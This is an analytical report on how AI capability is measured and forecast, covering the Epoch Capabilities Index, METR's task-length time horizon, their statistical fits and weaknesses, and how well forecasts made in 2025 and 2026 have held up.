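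| ECI of the AI model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models cover that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in eleven months on ARC-AGI.

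Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that nobody has run on the same benchmark. For example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 2. Model A, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 73%, which implies a capability of 1.5. Model B, tested only on the hard one, also scores 73%. A third model has results on both. Its 88% on the easy benchmark implies a capability of 2, and its 27% on the hard one implies that it is half a unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 2.5. Model B's score puts it half a unit above that difficulty, at 3, so it is 1.5 units more capable than model A.

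With real data the slopes are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities and difficulties, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted 253 numbers, about one for every five scores, to bring the predicted scores close to the actual ones. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this raw scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the raw scale to get ECI points. The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily over time.

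### Averages of chosen tests

A simpler index averages the scores from a chosen set of benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way, with weights it chooses. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's November 2026 model a score of 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models.

An average of test scores is easy to recalculate and inspect, but using it for forecasting depends on keeping the same tests. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three tests, for an average of 80%. Replacing the easiest test with one on which the model scores 10% lowers the average to 53%, although the model is unchanged. With the same tests, the average flattens as it approaches 100%. The ECI has no maximum, and adding a hard benchmark should leave a model's score roughly where it was, because fitting the index also estimates the new benchmark's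 difficulty.

Like the composite scores for fighters, the ECI depends on judgement about weights. Epoch AI decides which benchmarks to include, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would nearly double its weight. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, but it also has to rely partly on scores that developers report for their own models.

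Anthropic publishes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it releases some models. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this version uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but Anthropic shows the results only as a plot. Outsiders therefore can't refit the index or check how much the internal benchmarks affect it.

### The Bayesian version of 2026

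On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI published a new way of fitting the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The earlier method found the single best value of each capability, difficulty and slope, while the Bayesian method gives each a probability distribution over the values that fit the scores reasonably well. The published ECI is the average of a model's capability distribution, with a range that contains 90% of it. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

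Epoch AI can now estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error range because they define the scale, and every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

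On the logistic curve in the new fit, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that score alone would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points if Epoch AI recorded it as 99%. The fit reduces this effect by allowing for noise and weighing each result against the model's other scores. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, finds that the choice of value still matters. It will matter more as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

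### Does a point mean the same everywhere?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, a ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds by e^(0.21 × 10), or about eight.

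Equal multiples of the odds need not be equal amounts of capability, though. Define a new capability C′ as e^C and a new difficulty D′ as e^D. The formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^α)

Researchers can exponentiate an index's capability scale without changing the scores it predicts, as long as they adjust the formula linking capability to scores to match. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 then become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady growth becomes exponential growth. Both versions fit the scores equally well, and researchers choose between them by convention. IQ scores have the same weakness, because psychologists set their spacing by assuming how intelligence is distributed.

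Ho and colleagues also tried a curve in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then level off. It explained 87% of the variation in the scores, compared with 86% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The assumption that benchmarks follow a logistic curve therefore rests mostly on convenience.

Forecasters can still predict the ECI itself, since a trend can be steady for years even on a scale whose spacing is set by convention. The spacing matters when they use a difference in ECI points to predict something else. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points, although a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out.

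### A price index that depends on the spacing

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a capability scale to measure how fast AI services of constant quality became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026, and tested how much the scale's spacing mattered.

The standard method follows the list price of each model from month to month. By that method prices fell only about 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead. Zhu therefore adjusted prices for quality with a hedonic regression, using capability as the measure of quality:

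log price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

The month effects form the price index, and β is how steeply prices rise with capability. Zhu estimated capability with a formula much like the ECI's, from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The resulting ranking agreed closely with the ECI's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. (A value of 1 would mean identical order.)

Ten of the benchmarks, called anchors, link the two ends of the scale because they have results from both older and newer models. Zhu checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models from different years and found differences in six of the nine that could be tested. These differences would arise if developers had trained newer models on a benchmark's questions, since those models would do better on it than their results on other tests suggest. However, models from different years also differ in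 other ways.

Leaving out the six flagged anchors barely changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998), but the price index changed a lot. The table shows the yearly fall in price at constant capability under three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
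| Several random draws of each capability | 40% | 29% |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

The slowdown is statistically clear in the last two rows. In the first row, which Zhu had chosen in advance as the main method, it could be due to chance.

The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the flagged anchors. But when the estimates are treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much with those anchors and 1.6 times as much without them. This suggests that trends in average capability are fairly robust to the choice of anchors, but that estimates based on distances between models may not be. Checking that the ranking looks right does not test those distances. Ho and colleagues relied partly on such a check when they noted that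 their rankings match users' experience.

The price index would itself be hard to extrapolate. Half of its total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when strong cheap models entered the market, and it did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu's first version reported a faster fall, equivalent to 52% a year. It included August 2026, when the source of the price data changed, and this change caused much of that month's apparent fall. Zhu states that the measured rate does not support forecasts of later months.

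Other measures of AI prices show far larger falls. Zhu cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Their estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level, while Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including expensive models. Zhu could not determine whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because the only counts of how much text each model generates per task date from summer 2026.

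### One ability or several

A single capability number makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 25 it explained 71%.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two patterns that explain most of the variation in nearly the same data. One is close to the general score, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

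Models with almost the same ECI can perform very differently on the same benchmark. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 139.2 and xAI's Grok-3 mini at 140.1, but on a set of competition mathematics problems Claude scored 58% and Grok 78%. If the models differed in only one ability, an ECI gap of less than a point could account for a few percentage points at most. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity as well as the general one, and cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index despite being very good in its own field.

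The number of abilities remains an open question, which Zhu could not settle because too few models have results on the same benchmarks. Five benchmarks had results for each question, so Zhu could also rank the models on each of those benchmarks alone. The typical rank correlation with the general scale was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was 0.10, so a model's general score barely predicts its performance on chess puzzles.

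Forecasters can ignore differences between abilities while all the abilities grow together. If developers shift their effort from one ability to another, the general index can stay on trend while some abilities improve quickly and others stall. The index can also speed up when only a few abilities have. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that AI had improved faster on several measures since these models arrived in 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. Benchmarks need checkable answers too, so an index built from them probably overstates how general the speed-up was.

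### Tuning and refitting

Developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark and raise its score without making it more useful. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a result with those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 raw units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is weak evidence of tuning. The test could also miss tuning, because a developer may train on a benchmark without publishing a score, and tuning on one benchmark may improve results on similar ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models trail the best proprietary ones.

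A model's ECI can also change without new tests of that model, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together whenever new results arrive. Most of these changes are small, but the choice of data can affect the trend. Ho and colleagues used models from 2023 onwards and found that the best models gained 0.55 raw units a year. When they added the sparser results from earlier years, the rate fell to 0.42. Removing random sets of benchmarks mattered less, with 95% of the resulting rates between 0.43 and 0.64.

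New benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them and the fit can't distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. A later refit with better scores can correct this, but it may also change the estimated capabilities of the leading models, which determine the end of the trend line.

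### The forecasting record

Ho and colleagues published a forecast along with their method in late 2025. They extended the rate of 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67) and projected that the best model in October 2028 would have a capability of about 4.4. Reaching that level would take about three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They called the forecast naive because it assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue to do so.

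A hindcast from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models and chosen as the worst case, was slightly too low for the following year. Adding data from before 2023 made the hindcast worse. Longer records had improved Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs, but most of those costs had changed at a steadier pace than AI capability.

In a fit with two straight lines, the best models gained 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This falls just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. Later data strengthen the case for an acceleration, since Epoch AI finds that the record ECI has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of non-reasoning models.

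The first real test came in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised it to 174. Bogaart and colleagues report that 174 was above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models, but note that it is only one data point. The table compares 174 with the range that the published rates imply for November 2026. A range is needed because the ECI's two reference points convert to raw units only roughly. The raw scores list two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they list GPT-5 at its high setting, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* used the medium setting to define a score of 150.

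| Forecast for November 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|
| No change since GPT-5 | about 150 |
| 0.55 raw units a year, as published | 167–171 |
| 0.69 raw units a year, the rate since April 2024 | 170–175 |
| Actual (Claude Fable 5.2) | 174 |

The published line was therefore 3 to 7 points too low after 13 months, or about three to six months of progress at 14 points a year. A percentage or log error would be meaningless because the ECI has no true zero. The published line did well for a simple extrapolation, and the forecast of no change was off by well over a year. But 13 months is a short lead time, and the forecast runs to 2028.

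Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, did about as well. In March 2026, traders in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave the highest probability, 29%, to a score between 170 and 175, and the median forecast was about 172. They later moved some probability to scores of 175 to 180. The market closes at the end of December, so a late release could still change the result.

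Whether the line holds until 2028 depends partly on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed the same, and that growing compute fivefold a year adds about 0.27 more. The total is close to the observed 0.55. If growth in compute fell to 3.6-fold a year, its likely rate once training runs stop getting longer, its contribution would drop to about 0.22 and the total would drop by roughly a tenth. These estimates are rough because Ho and colleagues derived them from three families of Meta's Llama models, and one family gives a rate of algorithmic progress five times as high as another.

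Checking the forecast in 2028 will take some care, because Epoch AI has already changed its method once and may move the reference points. If that happens, Manifold's rules let the person who settles the bet adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous. Ho and colleagues also stated their forecast as three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is easier to check. Stretching or shifting the scale changes every distance on it by the same factor, so the ratio between two jumps stays the same.

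## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon uses hours of human work to express what an AI model can do. This makes it easier to understand than a score of 174 on the ECI, which means nothing to an outsider without an explanation of the scale. The New York Times has compared METR's chart, which plots time horizons against release dates, to Moore's law. Since 2025, forecasters have extended the chart's trend line more often than any other in AI.

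### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR recruits software engineers and times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the successful times only, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a human time of two hours.

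Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, and α and β are constants for that model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, which is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, METR estimated in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve (α ≈ 4.0, β ≈ 0.56), which gives a success rate for tasks of any length.

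| Human time | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve has only two constants, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR notes that, as a result, a model that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because its curve becomes flatter.

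Tasks of a given length are largely a mixture of ones the model can do and ones it can't, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the model fails half its attempts at each task of that length. If repeated runs on a task were independent draws from METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

### Why METR measures in hours

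METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to know most of what they needed for single steps but to fail at stringing many steps together. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models of the time completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

Measuring tasks in time also lets researchers compare models that share no useful benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, and concludes that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder". The ratio of the times is correct, but calling it a ratio of difficulty assumes that a task ten times as long is always harder by the same amount.

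The method also works only where the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. Human time is a good predictor for METR's software tasks, but its correlation with AI success was low when METR tried video understanding. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues also found a low correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. By contrast, the ECI can include any benchmark because its scale is not tied to anything outside the index.

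### A doubling time that depends on the tasks

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the task set, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then used each set to estimate the doubling time over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
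|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the revision, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning them. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the revised tasks because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimates rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

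The two task sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. The shift is more striking because the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth even though most of the tasks stayed the same.

The choice of period matters even more. A forecaster in January 2026 could have started from the 320 minutes measured for Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025, and used any of the three revised rates to project forward to 20 November 2026. The rate since 2019 gives 19 hours, the rate since 2023 gives 36 hours and the rate since 2024 gives 90 hours. All three rates are defensible readings of the same data, but the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year.

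### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the tasks had become almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR stopped adding points to the original chart after May. It published a replacement on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new time horizons and a separate capability index, the MCI, which has its own statistical model.

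The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one. On it the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. (Several press accounts give four months as the original chart's doubling time, which is the later rate; the original figure was seven.)

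METR also added open-ended tasks from AI research that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

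The likely reason for the shortfall is that reinforcement learning works best on answers a program can check, while the value of a research direction may become clear only months later. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall did not surprise him and that he welcomed the more creative tests.

These results are a useful warning about what the time horizon covers, but forecasters cannot extrapolate from them. If every model's designs are judged useless, a model that is close to producing a useful design gets the same score as one that is far from it. A trend in judgement tasks can be measured only once some model starts to pass them. METR's staff judged the designs, and they specialise in evaluation design, so their standard was probably high.

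### Scoring the forecasts

The update provides a result for checking earlier forecasts, with a working week counted as 40 hours. Some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so a release late in the year could still change their scores. Each error in the table is the ratio between the forecast and the result.

| Forecast | Made in | For | Time horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling | March 2025 | November 2026 | 8 hours | 5 times too low |
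| AI 2027, at 80% success | April 2025 | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 4 to 8 times too high |
| Greenblatt's doubling times | August 2025 | November 2026 | 16 to 25 hours | 1.6 to 2.4 times too low |
| Poll of METR staff | Late 2025 | End of 2026 | Just over 20 hours | 2 times too low |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | 1.7 times too low |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 2.5 times too high |

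The first row starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and assumes three doublings by November 2026. METR had already noticed in 2025 that progress since 2024 looked faster, with horizons doubling roughly every four months, but it had data from only a handful of models. The four-month rate gives about 36 hours from the same starting point, which is almost exactly right. As with the ECI, the longer record gave the worse forecast because the rate of progress had changed around the time reasoning models arrived.

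AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, went further and assumed that each doubling would come faster than the last. On its curve, models in 2027 would complete software tasks that take people years, with an 80% success rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and another reader replied that the curve stood at four hours by the end of that year. Matching the curve would have taken a nearly tenfold rise in five months. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by the end of the year was about half an hour, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December and METR measured later, reached about an hour.

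METR's 80% horizon is the less reliable of its two figures, so the size of that miss is uncertain, but its direction is clear. The gap had not closed by autumn 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work inside two companies with the AI 2027 curve and with horizons inferred from the ECI. Its ratios imply that the AI 2027 curve was about three times as high as the ECI-based estimate for the same models.

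AI 2027 has done better on one of its outcomes. METR estimated in early November that AI was roughly doubling the speed of AI research at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If both scores stand, the scenario overestimated how fast the index would rise but expected the research speedup, which the index was supposed to help predict, too late.

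Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, revised his expectations in the opposite direction. In August 2025 he wrote that he had thought eight-hour horizons were a real possibility by then, but that GPT-5 showed progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He put the doubling time at about 135 days during 2025 and 165 days over the previous two years. Extending those two rates from GPT-5 gives the range in the table. He was right to discard the fastest scenarios, but his revised expectations were a little too slow.

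The METR staff who answered the poll in late 2025 gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Only ten to twelve people answered. They also gave about a 60% chance that METR could report a comparable figure. Their doubt was reasonable, since METR needed a new set of tasks to do so.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and a doubling time of a little over six months, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, then raised the figure because recent progress might be faster. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was far too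 conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

On a logarithmic scale, the result is closer to her January forecast than to her March one, and it lies at the top of her original range. The February measurement that changed her mind had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as she noted. If its estimate of 12 hours were accurate, the horizon would have doubled less than twice in the next nine months, or once every five and a half months, which is slower than the trend on either task set. The February estimate was more likely too high. She also had other reasons for her revision, such as agents that had written a C compiler, but those tasks had unusually precise specifications, and her forecast excluded such tasks.

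Forecasters who shared her original doubling time kept underestimating the pace of progress even after Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Understanding AI assumed that task length would keep doubling every six or seven months, and expected AI to complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. AI completed week-long tasks in 2026.

The smaller errors in the table are within the measurement uncertainty. According to METR (2026), the confidence interval on a model's horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction. The forecasts by Greenblatt, the METR staff and Cotra (in January) were therefore all roughly right, while the seven-month line and AI 2027 missed by more than measurement error can explain.

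### How long is a task?

METR calculates every time horizon from human completion times, which it treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times when calculating the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's engineers had been systematically faster or slower than typical engineers, by as much as individual engineers differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people never finished.

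Both results follow from the logarithmic axis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when the line reaches a given length by about four months. The time horizon is therefore better suited to forecasting when models will reach a given level on METR's scale than to stating what today's models can do.

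If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would appear to take less time than they would take an ordinary engineer. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. No task was longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks rated longer than eight hours, so the suite had few tasks left that could distinguish it from a better model.

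With so few hard tasks, the estimates begin to depend heavily on how the data are modelled. According to METR, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In early 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

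### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even if task times were measured perfectly, an hour need not always represent the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all AI models, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve scores they tried.

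Their curve is nearly straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which mainly affects models from roughly the GPT-4 era. The new estimates for some of those models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

This matters for forecasting because nobody knows the curve's shape beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch would let horizons grow from weeks to months with little improvement in the models, while a steep stretch would slow that growth even as the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's straight-line fit would not show either.

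They don't dispute the exponential trend, since the fit doesn't use release dates. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, the points shared 99.6% of their variation with METR's published horizons, a closer match than their own improved horizons gave. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of those tasks, which makes the trend more credible but casts doubt on the axis label.

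Task length also has the same spacing problem as the ECI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI is an interval scale, because each measures something related to capability and may stretch it in some places and compress it in others. The flat stretch is a documented example of this distortion.

Cotra also questions whether time horizons will stay meaningful for very long tasks. A team can divide a project of several months into pieces, which it can't do with the debugging of a single error, and many long projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI model that can reliably do 80 hours of work could keep working on projects of any size, with other copies of it assigning the pieces and keeping records, and its horizon would no longer mean much. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a long project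 benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting a six-month job cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Checking the horizon against the ECI

When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it gave a rule that 5 points correspond to one doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, so the two measures can be checked against each other. By this rule, the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 implies 4.8 doublings, or a 28-fold increase in task length.

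GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised ones. Multiplying by 28 gives 64 or 100 hours for Fable 5.2, which is 1.6 to 2.5 times the 40-hour working week that METR's update implies. But the only model Faisal names at that level is GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. Its 19-point lead over GPT-5 implies a 14-fold rise, to between 32 and 50 hours, with 40 hours near the middle of that range. The rule held up well for Astra over more than a year and several rounds of new models. It also implies that Fable 5.2's horizon is about twice Astra's, which METR can check.

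The two indices agree less well on speed. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the rule of 5 points per doubling implies that task length doubles every 4.3 months, against METR's 3.6. Matching METR's pace would require a doubling every 4.2 points. Over 24 points, that difference turns a 28-fold rise into a 52-fold one, so converting one index into the other is reliable only over a few points.

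The agreement on Astra is also not strong evidence that either index tracks AI capability in general. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and METR's time horizon is based mostly on software tasks, so an index of other kinds of work could move quite differently.

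## The argument from an index trend to a forecast about AI

Many forecasts about AI start with a line on a chart and end with an event. METR's time horizon, for example, stands at about 40 hours and has recently doubled every 3.6 months. On that trend it reaches 2,000 hours, a working year, in the summer of 2028, so a forecaster might conclude that companies will hand year-long software projects to AI by then. That conclusion needs four premises:

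1. The index measures the same thing throughout.
2. Its trend will continue.
3. Past forecast errors show how wide the uncertainty should be.
4. A given value of the index brings a given effect in the real world.

A forecaster who only wants the future value of the index can do without the last one.

### Does the index keep measuring the same thing?

A model's ECI can change even when the model does not. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the same models at 169 and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. The three-point difference for GPT-6 Astra equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, which matters little in a three-year forecast but a good deal in a forecast for next spring.

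The mix of tests is a bigger worry. Lee also gives separate scores for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and software engineering, where it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. If the mix can decide which of two models leads, it can also affect the slope of a trend, and the mix changes over the years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a series running from 2023 to 2029 will start and end on almost entirely different tests. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that index scores may tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in reaction to the latest models.

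Still, the trends have persisted through several changes of this kind. METR has changed its tasks twice and found exponential growth each time, although the January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions when it tested for acceleration with four versions of its data, including one that connects record-setting models with a line so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

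The premise is roughly true of software and mathematics tasks that a program can grade. It is much less certain for AI capability in general, since the best models still fail METR's tasks that call for judgement.

### Money, chips and electricity

Growth in training compute has driven much of the rise in the indices, but budgets and the useful length of a training run will soon limit that growth. Larger runs also need data centres with more chips and electricity, which take years to build. These limits would probably slow the rise in the indices before they stopped it, since the expected slowdown in compute growth would lower the ECI's pace by only about a tenth.

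Revenue pays for some of this growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth sped up because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, made up a rising share of revenue. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year, and neither company's own growth rate had increased. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing close to tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total.

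People may also choose to slow AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. World population stopped following its hyperbolic trend largely because people chose to have fewer children, and no curve fitted to the earlier figures could have predicted that.

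### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also bend upwards if AI systems speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of its AI development to AI, and that this could, though not inevitably, lead to a system that designs its own successor. Better models would then speed up the development of the next ones, much as more people once produced more technology.

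Speeding up researchers may not speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that quadrupling the speed of researchers' work would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the relation is a power law, the exponent is about 0.4, and researchers would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood's best guess for the speed-up at Anthropic was a factor of 1.55, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast under the same power law.

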